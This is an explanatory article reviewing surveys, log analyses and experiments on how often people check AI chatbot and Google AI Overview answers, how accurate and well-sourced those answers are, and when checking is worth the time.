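The widely repeated claim that 92% of people do not check AI answers appears to come from a much narrower survey question, about how often people follow the links in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results. Exploding Topics, a trends website owned by the search-marketing company Semrush, surveyed 1,115 adults in the United States and put the question to the 1,027 who had noticed an increase in AI-generated content. *The AI Trust Gap* (Martin, 2025) reports that 7.71% said they always follow the links, another 10.97% said they usually do, and more than 40% said they rarely or never do. Subtracting the 7.71% from 100% gives the 92%, which therefore includes people who usually follow the links.

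Dataconomy's *We use AI billions of times a day* (2025) correctly described what seems to be the same survey as being about links in AI Overviews. Other accounts were less precise. In *Fallacies*, the blogger aetherscry (2025) discusses a news article headlined "92 Percent of People Don't Check Their AI Answers". The article's other figures, such as the 42.1% of users who had found inaccurate or misleading content in AI Overviews, match Martin's. Exit78's *The Quiet Problem With AI* says that about 8% of web users consistently check AI-generated answers for accuracy. AI Reliance Test's *92% of People Don't Verify AI Answers* (2026) says that 92% of AI users "never fact-check" what they receive.

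None of these versions follows from the original question. The 92% would include anyone who follows the links nine times out of ten, or who ignores them and runs a separate search. The 8%, only about 80 people, may include some who click to read more rather than because they doubt the summary.

Not clicking isn't the same as believing, either, as aetherscry points out. Among respondents who never follow the links, only 1.96% said they always trust AI Overviews. Among those who always follow them, 62.82% did. Some of the people who never click may simply disregard the summary, in which case they have nothing to check. (Some respondents may also tend to answer "always" to everything, which would produce the same pattern.)

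A fairer summary is that over 40% of the Americans surveyed say they rarely or never open the sources of an AI Overview. Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025), which covers six countries, reports a lower figure for AI search answers, with 28% saying they rarely or never click through and one third saying they consistently do.

### What people type after an answer

Conversation records show what people did inside the chat window. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs come from 98,007 English-language conversations in two collections, ShareChat and WildChat. ShareChat consists of conversations that people chose to share publicly, and the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to have recorded.

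An LLM sorted the users' messages into four groups. Suppose a chatbot says an agency's official notice gives Friday as the application deadline. A user who replies "Where does it say that?" is checking, which means asking for evidence or confirmation without offering a different answer. A user who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging. A user who carries on without doing either is accepting. The fourth group contains replies that don't engage with a checkable claim or recommendation. Biswas and Lin excluded this group when they calculated how often people question answers.

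Of the remaining 368,644 replies, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). Challenges seem to be more common than checks. After a user had accepted one answer, the next reply was a check in 8.2% of cases and a challenge in 10.1%. The paper gives these two rates for each kind of previous reply. If the mix of replies stays stable over a conversation, the rates imply that roughly 12% of replies to checkable answers were checks and 18% were challenges. These add up to slightly more than 28.7%, so the split is approximate.

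The study counts "Are you sure?" as a check, although asking this doesn't verify the answer, so 28.7% is not the share of answers that people verify. A user who challenges an answer may have looked the matter up or may simply remember something different. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether users' objections were correct.

The figure also misses a good deal of verification because the records contain no clicks or searches. A user who opens a source, finds that it supports the answer and moves on to the next question is counted as accepting the answer. Answers that received no reply are excluded, including the last answer in any conversation that ends with one. The user may have gone to verify that answer or may have copied it straight into an essay.

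Biswas and Lin had one person review samples of the LLM's labels. The reviewer agreed with 92% of the "challenging" labels, 89% of the "checking" ones and 81% of the "accepting" ones, so almost one in five replies labeled "accepting" may belong in another group, possibly checking or challenging. With only one reviewer, the study can't show whether two people would label the replies the same way.

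Only 1.33% of the answers contained a written-out web address, while software flagged 31.9% as invoking research, experts, reports or another outside authority. In a sample of about 20 flagged answers, only 67% contained such language. Adjusting for this lowers the 31.9% to about 21%, which is still 16 times the share with a web address. Some chatbots show their sources in a separate panel that the saved records may not include, so users may have seen more sources than the records contain. Still, the shortage of web addresses fits a finding from F-Secure, whose respondents' most common reason for not checking, at 37.5%, was that they had no reliable source to check against.

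People were more likely to question or challenge an answer if it contained a web address. Relative to acceptance, questioning was 1.73 times as likely with an address as without one, and challenging was 1.86 times as likely, after adjustment for topic, length and other factors. Links may remind people to check, or people may ask for links when they are already sceptical, but these records can't distinguish between the two explanations.

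Data from WildChat and ShareChat don't support Axios's suggestion that people might stop checking answers as models become more accurate. In WildChat, users questioned or disputed 20.1% of checkable answers from a version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of those from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. In ShareChat, the rate was 37.6% for ChatGPT's reasoning models and 32.5% for its other models. These comparisons are a weak test, though, because users weren't randomly assigned to models and may have brought harder questions to the newer ones.

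### Which pages people open

Researchers can also record what people open while using a chatbot. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates put questions to nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions included why leaves change colour in the autumn and whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change. The students had to study each answer and judge its accuracy. The researchers told them nothing about the references and recorded how often they hovered over or clicked on one.

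Hover and click rates both stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 on a five-point scale, even for systems with poorer references. Students were told to judge accuracy, which should have encouraged checking, so click rates in everyday use could well be lower. But some students probably already knew why leaves change colour and had less need to check, and a person can read a source's name on the screen without hovering over it. Twelve students are also too few to rank nine systems reliably.

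Another experiment found far more checking. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. For example, one question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror, and the chatbot answered either bottlenose dolphins, which was correct, or Asian elephants. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the address of every page they visited.

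In this experiment, 72% of participants opened at least one outside page. For each question, between 62% and 64% did so. If we count only pages without AI-generated answers, 82 people opened at least one for each of the six questions, and 63 never opened one.

Several features of the design encouraged checking. The search button was below the chatbot, the questions were hard, and participants knew that the extension was recording them. Most people who started the survey dropped out after the introduction, which the researchers attributed to having to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical. The rates are best read as how much people check when checking is easy and they know they are being recorded.

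The two experiments also counted different things. Ouyang and Narechania counted only the use of references that the AI system supplied, while Yazan and colleagues counted every page their participants visited. Only 1% of the non-AI pages in that second count came from the chatbot's links. People who wanted to verify an answer mostly ran their own search. In the survey that National Law Review reports, 72% of AI users said they turn to Google to fact-check an answer, while 46% said they check the sources that the AI tool provides. A low click rate on a chatbot's references therefore doesn't show that people accept its answers without checking them.

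| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Martin | People who say they always follow links in Google's AI Overviews | 7.7% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Click rate on ChatGPT's references, the most used of nine systems | about 12% |
| National Law Review | AI users who say they always verify AI-generated information | 17.4% |
| Biswas and Lin | Replies to checkable answers that question or dispute them | 28.7% |
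| F-Secure | Chatbot users who say they regularly check answers | 29.9% |
| Yazan and colleagues | Participants who opened a non-AI page for all six questions | 41% |
| Yazan and colleagues | Participants who opened any outside page at least once | 72% |

The per-question rate of 62% to 64% comes closest to measuring v, the chance that a person verifies a wrong answer, because half of the answers in that experiment were wrong and the researchers could see which pages people opened. But even this rate doesn't measure v directly, because opening a page is only the start of verification. Participants who visited more non-AI pages did not answer more accurately.

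### What makes people check

In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, whether participants opened a non-AI page depended much more on the person than on the question. On the scale used by their statistical model, differences between people accounted for about 90% of the variation that the measured factors didn't explain, and differences between the six questions accounted for almost none. Most participants opened a non-AI page either for nearly every question or for almost none.

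Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor. People who trusted them more were much less likely to open a non-AI page and somewhat less likely to consult another AI tool, but more likely to ask further questions of the chatbot whose answer they were judging. The researchers treat this trust as an attitude people had before the task, but they measured it afterward. Participants who had just searched and found that the chatbot was wrong might well have reported less trust, so some of the association could come from checking lowering trust.

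Participants were also more likely to open a non-AI page if they thought the question was difficult for a chatbot. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived difficulty raised the odds by about half. Familiarity with the topic, knowledge of chatbots, and a warm, emoji-filled style of answer made no clear difference.

The researchers detected no difference in how often people checked the chatbot's right and wrong answers. This is a problem for human review, because a reviewer with limited time needs to spend it on the answers most likely to be wrong. But the researchers had made the wrong answers hard to spot by choosing ones that were common in search results and giving right and wrong answers a similar structure. People would presumably check wrong answers more often if the errors were more obvious.

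Participants' accounts of their checking do not match the records very well. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. Yet only 54 people opened non-AI pages for some questions and not for others. Some of the remaining 61 may have varied their use of other AI tools, or asked the chatbot more about some questions than others. Even so, people seem to think their checking is more selective than it is.

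The conversation records also show that checking is unevenly spread. Among conversations with at least five replies to checkable answers, Biswas and Lin found that users in the most doubtful tenth of conversations questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one. This is mostly because some conversations contain more doubt throughout, not because one doubt leads to another. When the researchers compared replies within the same conversation, the effect became much smaller or nearly disappeared, depending on the method.

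Each conversation combines a person with a task, so these records can't show which of the two is responsible for how much checking takes place. The task clearly has some influence. Conversations full of questions and objections made up 14.0% of those about technical help and 12.4% of those that sought information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. One likely reason is that users can see when a computer program doesn't work, while a draft email may contain no fact to dispute. Still, the task predicts users' reactions only weakly. Biswas and Lin's model, which used the topic, the purpose of the request and the position in the conversation, scored 0.592 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on features of the answer, such as hedging or links, scored lower, at 0.551.

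F-Secure found that 41.4% of people who use chatbots for many kinds of task rarely or never check the answers, compared with 25.8% of those who use them for only a few tasks or for simple ones. F-Secure offers two possible explanations but cannot tell which is right. Using a chatbot for many tasks may give people a general trust in it, which then replaces judging its reliability on each topic. Or people who never checked much may have been more comfortable using a chatbot for everything because they did not notice its mistakes.

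### When not checking is reasonable

Yazan and colleagues cite research in which 88% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking. Nobody could verify all of these and still save time by using a chatbot, so a low rate of checking is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the quantities in the earlier formula and on two more. Let L be the cost of using a wrong answer and K the cost of one check, both in minutes. A person who wants to save time overall should check if

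e·c·(d1 − d0)·L > K

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. With the invented figures used before (e = 10%, c = 90%, d1 = 60% and d0 = 10%), it is 4.5% of L. A two-minute check is then worthwhile only if the error would cause a loss equivalent to more than about 44 minutes. An error in the dose of a medicine plainly would, however one converts harm into minutes, but an error in the name of a half-remembered film would not. If the error rate halves, the threshold doubles to about 89 minutes, so people should check less as models improve, provided that the stakes stay the same.

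Whether people need to look up an AI's answer depends on what they already know as well as on the stakes. Someone who asks for a word that is on the tip of their tongue will recognise the right one, and an experienced programmer may see at once that a line of code is wrong. Looking the answer up would help them catch almost no additional errors. Researchers who have only a log of clicks or replies can't tell these people from those who accept whatever appears on the screen.

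The participants who never opened a page in the experiment may have been acting reasonably. Their bonus was £0.10 per question, and they earned £12.50 an hour. At that rate, £0.10 is the pay for 29 seconds, so a longer search wasn't worth the money even if it guaranteed the right answer. The 82 people who opened a non-AI page for every question must therefore have had another motive, such as curiosity or a wish to do the job properly. Their behaviour in a task with such small stakes is weak evidence of what they would do with a medical question.

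Low rates of checking would be easier to call reasonable if people clearly checked more when more was at stake. The Reuters Institute reports that many people say they verify AI search answers especially on health and politics, treating the AI answer as a first pass before they turn to other sources. F-Secure says instead that the effort people put into checking does not rise with the sensitivity of the task, but its figures compare kinds of users, not kinds of questions. In its survey, 33.9% had asked a chatbot for personal advice on health, money or relationships, 25.2% had followed its advice on a major decision, and 30.9% had relied on an answer without checking it. The unchecked answers could be mostly trivial, or they could include much of the personal advice and many of the major decisions.

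The reasons people give for not checking are more worrying than the rate. In F-Secure's survey, 47.3% of respondents agreed that if a response sounds right, they don't question it further, and 33.2% had trusted an answer because of its confident tone. Wrong answers don't usually sound wrong, so the sound of an answer is a poor guide to e, the quantity people most need to estimate.

People who rarely check AI answers also have little chance to correct a wrong estimate of how reliable the AI is. Many know that AI makes mistakes. In Martin's survey, 71.15% of respondents had come across at least one significant mistake in an AI Overview. But errors that people don't notice can't change their estimate. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions about tenancy law and verifies none of the answers may see no errors, even if two of the answers were wrong. They may then conclude that the chatbot is reliable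 on tenancy law and see little reason to check the next answer.

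## Checking after AI-assisted search

People who search the web now often get an AI answer whether or not they asked for one. Google's AI Overviews reach more than 2 billion users by Google's own count, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that many of them may not realise a machine wrote the text. The case for checking such answers more often usually runs like this:

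1. AI search is wrong often enough to matter.
2. A single written answer lacks the cues that help people judge a list of results.
3. People rarely open the sources that the answer cites.
4. So wrong answers end up in what people believe and decide.

Researchers can measure the first three directly. The conclusion follows from them only if opening the sources would have exposed the errors, and the evidence on that is mixed.

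### How often AI search is wrong

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. It searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions, and had another LLM compare each Overview with the answer key. In early 2026, when the Gemini 3 model wrote the Overviews, about 91% of those that Oumi could assess contained the correct answer.

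A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. The errors probably matter little, because Gemini models score within about three points of their SimpleQA result on a smaller, corrected set that Google prefers. The second objection is more serious, because SimpleQA's questions are harder than most searches and the 9% error rate may therefore overstate how often Overviews are wrong in everyday use. But Oumi counted an Overview as correct if it answered the question, whatever else it contained. For example, an Overview that gave the right year for a treaty but misnamed two of the signatories would have counted as correct.

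Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 queries from its lists of trending searches. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the pages that the Overview cited. They found that 4.1% of the claims conflicted with those pages. Another 7.0% did not appear in the page text that the researchers could retrieve.

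A small share of wrong claims can affect many answers. If the 98,020 claims cover every Overview collected, each Overview made about 13 claims on average. If the conflicts were spread randomly, about 42% of Overviews would contain at least one claim that their own sources contradict. The true share is probably lower, since conflicts are likely to cluster in the worst Overviews. Some conflicts will also concern details that the reader didn't ask about.

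Errors may be more common on some subjects than others. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of searches about baby care and pregnancy. Google's AI Overviews disagreed with its Featured Snippets, an older feature that shows extracts from web pages, on 33% of the queries. Both rarely included medical safeguards.

### Whether the sources support the answer

Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four early AI search engines in 2023 and found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements, according to *Answer Bubbles*. Recent figures for AI Overviews are higher. Xu and colleagues' results imply that the cited pages support 89% of claims, while Oumi's figure is 67%.

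Part of the gap probably comes from the questions, since Oumi asked about obscure facts. The two audits also checked the claims against different amounts of text. Many links in an Overview lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi used only those passages, along with the page's title and address. Xu and colleagues collected the whole page. Their figure is therefore closer to what a patient reader could confirm, while Oumi's is closer to what a reader would find where the link leads. Oumi notes that Google may have drawn on other parts of the page, or on sources that it does not display.

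By Oumi's measure, only 39% of the Overviews were both correct and fully supported. Support got worse as accuracy improved. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers when Gemini 2 wrote the Overviews, and 56% when Gemini 3 did. Google says the study has "serious holes", according to The Decoder. One reason for caution is that Oumi measured support with its own product, and the manual check it describes covered only 25 accurate Overviews.

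A claim can be true even if the page it cites doesn't support it. Suppose an Overview correctly says that a bridge opened in 1932 but links to a page that gives only the bridge's length. A reader who opens the page can't check the date there and has to search again, trust the answer or discard it even though it's correct. The page wouldn't have exposed a wrong date either. In the earlier formula, poor citations reduce d1, the chance that verification exposes an error, so getting more people to click on the links would achieve less than it seems.

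Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the sites Overviews cited was largely independent of how accurately Overviews reproduced their content. Readers therefore cannot assume that an Overview is accurate because it cites a credible source.

Some cited pages may have been written by an LLM. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through a tool that detects AI-written text. The tool classified about 16% of the sources as AI-generated. The tool can be wrong, and an AI-generated page may be accurate. But if one model writes a page that contains an error and another model cites it, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

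### Cues in a list of results

Before opening any page in a list of search results, readers can see who published each one and whether the pages agree, two cues mentioned in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). Someone who looks up whether a medicine is safe with alcohol might find a hospital that advises against it and a forum user who says it is fine. The disagreement is a reason to read further, and the names suggest whom to believe. An AI answer may combine both claims into one sentence.

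AI answers that draw on web searches also contain fewer signs of doubt. Huang, Goyal and colleagues put 11,000 real search queries to GPT-4o-mini, with and without web search, and to Google. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's words without web search, 1.5% with it, and 1.0% of the words in Google's AI Overviews. Web search probably explains the difference between the two GPT-4o-mini figures, since the model is the same. AI Overviews come from a different model with a more clipped style, which may explain part of their lower figure.

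An answer that a model has just retrieved may need fewer hedges, and the word counts don't show whether the missing hedges would have marked the wrong answers. Words that express certainty also became rarer, falling from 1.0% without search to 0.7% with it and 0.5% in AI Overviews.

Ordinary results are also an imperfect standard. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were, on average, more credible than those on the first page of results for the same search. In *Answer Bubbles*, ordinary results included a Reddit page for 42% of queries, while AI Overviews cited one for 7%. Readers can still use the cues in the list of results if they scroll down past the Overview. However, the list will not always help them judge the Overview's sources, because nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear among the first-page results.

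### How rarely people open the sources

The best evidence on what people do after seeing an AI Overview comes from the Pew Research Center. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to let software record it throughout March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an Overview. The researchers looked at what people did immediately after each visit to a results page.

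| Next action | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a source cited in the Overview | about 1% | – |
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

By subtraction, about 65% of visits to pages with an Overview led to another Google search or a site the researchers could not match to the page.

The 1% figure is probably a little too low. The researchers could match only the first three cited links, so they missed clicks on any others. They also reconstructed the results pages on 10 and 11 April, by which time some Overviews may have changed. And they counted a session as over if the person left the browser for five seconds, so a brief switch to another program would have ended it.

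A more important limitation is that people can check an Overview without opening its sources. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, those who checked the chatbot mostly ran their own searches. Pew would count someone who checked an Overview this way among the 8% if they clicked on an ordinary result, or among the 65% if they searched again with different words.

Even so, people can catch few errors through the cited links. Suppose that 10,000 visits to pages with an Overview include 900 wrong answers, based on Oumi's figure for hard questions, and that people are no more likely to click when the answer is wrong. They would open a cited source for nine of the wrong answers and an ordinary search result for another 72.

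Pew's comparison doesn't prove that Overviews cause people to click less, because Google may show Overviews for questions that need less reading. The differences remained when the researchers controlled for the query's length and wording and each person's habits. Xu and colleagues also cite a randomized field experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%. People did not report being more satisfied with Overviews. So Overviews seem to discourage clicking, though perhaps by somewhat less than Pew's figures suggest.

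### Whether people who use LLMs browse less

*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, studied 4,394 people in a US browsing panel who began to use LLMs regularly between August 2023 and January 2024. Although LLMs could give them direct answers, these people visited more different websites each week than they had before, and for a short time they also made more ordinary searches. The paper does not claim that LLMs caused the change, since people may start using an LLM just when they face a complicated task.

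Gholami and colleagues also recorded 308 Chrome users from May 2025 onwards. When these people used search engines but no chatbot, they visited an average of 17.2 different sites in sessions with at least one AI Overview and 12.1 in sessions without one. Much of this gap may arise because sessions with more searches have more chances to produce an Overview and also include more sites. When the researchers compared sessions of similar length by the same person among chatbot users, the difference shrank to 1.7 to 2.6 sites.

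These findings are compatible with Pew's because Pew looked at the next action after a search, while Gholami and colleagues counted every site in a session. Sessions with searches typically lasted almost two hours, so a person might accept an Overview on train times and then spend an hour reading the news. Gholami and colleagues suggest that people use the time they save to visit more sites, which would mean more browsing without more checking.

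One of their results bears loosely on checking. In sessions that included both a search engine and an LLM, the researchers looked for the point where the person switched from one to the other for good. In 60% of these cases the switch was from the search engine to the LLM, and in 40% it was from the LLM to the search engine. Someone who looks up an LLM's answer would usually move from the LLM to the search engine. But people may also switch because they have started a new task, and the count omits anyone who searched and then returned to the LLM.

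### Choosing a delivery vehicle

Unlike browsing records, which don't show whether the answers were right, an experiment designed by Spatharioti and colleagues could show how many errors people missed. In spring 2023, they asked 90 people in the United States to imagine running a delivery business in a city. In each of five rounds, participants chose between two SUVs, and the right choice was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants used a search engine that returned a list of links. The other 51 used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences and gave no sources.

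For the last round, the researchers deliberately chose a comparison that the LLM tended to get wrong. The task called for cargo space with the rear seats folded down, but the LLM often gave the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's space with the seats up, which made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one.

| | Ordinary search | LLM search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
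| Average number of queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choices, first four rounds | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choices, last round | 93% | 47% |
| Average rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The small difference in accuracy in the first four rounds could easily be chance. LLM search took about half the time with no measurable loss of accuracy until the tool made a mistake.

The 47% is not a catch rate, because nearly half of the LLM users never saw the error. Thirty of the 51 sent a single query in the last round, and 23 of them got a wrong response and chose the wrong vehicle. The other seven got a right response and chose correctly. Ten people sent two queries, and four of them got wrong information and chose wrongly. The remaining 11 sent four or more queries, got accurate responses each time and chose correctly. All 27 people who received wrong information chose the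 wrong vehicle, and none of them asked again. The observed catch rate is therefore zero, although with so few people the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

Whether people encountered the error depended largely on how they asked. Most of the 23 had copied the whole question into the search box, while those who got a right answer from a single query tended to put it in their own words. People who asked several questions avoided the error without having to notice it. They may have been protected in the same way as a model that uses Chain-of-Verification, which also answers simple, separate questions better than one large one.

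The experiment provides little evidence on whether sources would have helped, since the LLM tool gave none. Participants could only ask the same tool again, and it always gave the same response to the same query. The 2023 version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, reports that they received a flat $4 with no bonus for right answers, so they had no financial reason to be careful. People spending their own money on a vehicle would presumably check more, but only if they suspected that something might be wrong, and these participants apparently didn't. They rated the reliability of the LLM's answers about as highly as the other group rated ordinary search results. By the last round, they had also seen the tool do well on four comparisons in a row.

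### Highlighting doubtful figures

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a visible warning would make people ask again. They recruited 120 people for three rounds of the same task, all with LLM search. One group saw plain text, another saw low-confidence numbers highlighted in red, and a third saw those numbers in red and the others highlighted in green. The colours depended on the probability that the model had assigned to each number as it wrote it. For a cargo space of 47.2 cubic feet, the system highlighted the number in red if the probability of "47" was 50% or less. The researchers used the older GPT-3 because OpenAI did not make these probabilities available for GPT-3.5.

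In the last round, which again contained a likely error, 26% of the plain-text group chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of the group with red highlighting alone and 58% of the group with red and green. The improvement came mainly from people who saw a figure highlighted in red and sent another query.

Colour highlighting directed people's checking towards the errors. In the plain-text group, 19 people began both the second and the third round by asking the tool to compare the two vehicles directly. All 19 chose correctly in the second round and wrongly in the third, and only two of them sent a meaningful follow-up query in either round. In the two groups with highlighting, 24 people began the second round this way, when the answer was right, and five of them followed up. In the third round, when the answer was often wrong, 15 of 31 followed up, so about half did not ask again even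 with a red figure in front of them. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, people checked right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

This experiment shows what a warning can do under favourable conditions. The researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one of the last round, so that a second query would help. Outside the laboratory, a model that is asked again may well repeat its mistake. The researchers had also picked an error to which the model assigned a low probability, so the error appeared in red. A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer, and a green background would then make the error more convincing. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities do not necessarily match how often the model is right, and that later stages of training can make the mismatch worse.

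### Search results next to the answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested whether people recognise errors when they can see search results. They had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write three answers to each of 54 questions: a correct one, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination. When the question was what happens if you swallow chewing gum, the correct answer was that it passes through the body undigested. The minor hallucination was an added claim that gum can often block the intestines and require medical attention. The major one was that gum wraps itself around the internal organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

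Each of the 560 participants, all from the United States, rated the accuracy of nine answers on a scale of 1 to 5. One group saw only the question and the answer. Another also saw a picture of the top three Google results for the question. A third had to run a Google search and upload a screenshot of the results.

| Average accuracy rating | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
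| Correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucinations | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucinations | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They lowered people's ratings of hallucinations without lowering their ratings of correct answers. Without search results, people rated correct answers 0.32 points higher than minor hallucinations. The gap was 0.62 points with supplied results and 0.74 after people did their own searches.

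People found errors equally well with the supplied results and with their own searches, but only their own searches raised their ratings of correct answers. About 91% of the results in both groups contained a correct answer, so better results don't explain the difference. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people distrust an AI system that appears to confirm its own answer. People who searched for themselves were also more confident in their ratings of correct answers.

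Minor hallucinations still scored above the midpoint of the scale in both search groups, even though the correct information was nearly always available. Some participants may not have read the results closely, and others may have missed the one false detail in a mostly accurate answer. This suggests a limit to how much urging people to check can help. Participants in the third group had to search, so v, the chance that a person verifies a wrong answer, was close to 100%, and they still missed errors. However, the study measured ratings, and a person who rates an answer 3.4 out of 5 might not use it.

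Companies may hesitate to show search results alongside AI answers. Participants who saw no search results gave the LLM an overall rating of 3.55 out of 5, while the two groups that saw them gave it 3.34 and 3.33. The LLM made a worse impression when people could see its mistakes, and having more to read may also have lowered their ratings.

### When a check is worth the time

Checking every answer can cancel the time saved by AI search. In the first experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, the LLM saved 1.8 minutes per choice, so someone who spent two minutes checking each answer would end up slower than with ordinary search.

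That is a reason not to check everything, but some checks are still worthwhile. The earlier rule compares the average loss that a check prevents with the time it takes. Rearranging it gives the error rate above which a check is worthwhile, and the table shows this rate for three invented checks. The first takes two minutes and catches 60% of the errors, not counting those that the person would have noticed anyway. The second catches the same share in 30 seconds, because the link leads straight to a passage that settles the matter. The third takes two minutes but catches only 30%, because the cited pages often don't cover the point.

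| Cost of a wrong answer | 2 minutes, catches 60% | 30 seconds, catches 60% | 2 minutes, catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 33% | 8.3% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 5.6% | 1.4% | 11% |
| 8 hours | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

At Oumi's error rate of 9%, an ordinary two-minute check is worthwhile if a mistake would waste an hour, but not if it would waste ten minutes. A link to the right passage makes checking fast enough to be worthwhile even when only ten minutes are at stake, while poor citations make it too slow even when an hour is. So whether people can reasonably skip the sources depends partly on how good the company's citations are.

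An average error rate is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is wrong, so a cue such as highlighting could save time. Suppose that 9% of answers are wrong, and that a system marks 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones as doubtful. It would mark about 15% of all answers. About 37% of the marked answers would be wrong, compared with about 4% of the unmarked ones. If an error wastes an hour, and a check takes two minutes and catches 60% of errors, then only the marked answers are worth checking. Checking them would take an average of 17 seconds per answer, so most of the 1.8 minutes saved would remain. It would catch 36% of all errors, compared with 60% if the reader checked every answer.

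The rule leaves out the risk that a check will lead people to abandon a right answer, for instance because the cited page doesn't mention it. Nahar and colleagues offer some reassurance, as they found that search results did not lower people's ratings of correct answers. The rule also leaves open whose losses to count, which can change the result. A student who copies a wrong date into an essay may lose one mark, while someone who passes on a wrong dose of medicine may lose nothing, because the harm falls on the person who takes it. If people count only their own losses, they will check too little whenever others rely on what they pass on.

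## How often people accept answers that are wrong

In everyday use, nobody knows in advance which AI answers are wrong, so it is hard to measure how often people catch the errors. Experimenters therefore plant errors, or choose questions they know a model gets wrong, and count how many people accept the answer. But participants then see far more errors than they would in everyday use.

### Trick questions and a rigged chatbot

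*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

In the first study, 359 people worked on problems in a university laboratory. 
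While 121 of them worked alone, the other 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the problems and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It gave a short, confident explanation with each answer.

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. They followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, so they caught 20.2% of its wrong answers. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, and those without it at 65. Participants whose chatbot was rigged to give more wrong answers were not measurably less confident.

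People followed the chatbot's wrong answers four times out of five, but some of them would have made the same mistake alone. The wrong answers were ones that people tend to think of by themselves, and participants without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of the problems. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. On problems where the chatbot was set to be wrong, people with access to it gave 31.5% right answers, 14.3 points fewer than people without it. This average includes problems on which they never opened the chat. If the chatbot made no difference to those, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the problems where people did consult it, which means that about 27 of every 100 wrong answers it gave them displaced a right answer, on balance.

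When the chatbot was right, accuracy rose to 71.0%. Averaged over the two kinds of problem, accuracy was about 51%, so people did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none. On these figures, people would do as well with the chatbot as without it if it were right about 36% of the time. That figure is so low only because people find these problems hard. In a task that people usually get right by themselves, a chatbot that was wrong this often would do much more harm than good.

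Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt AI output with minimal scrutiny. But they infer the lack of scrutiny from participants' answers. Someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball problem and still answered 10 cents looks the same in these data as someone who copied the chatbot.

### Time limits, bonuses and feedback

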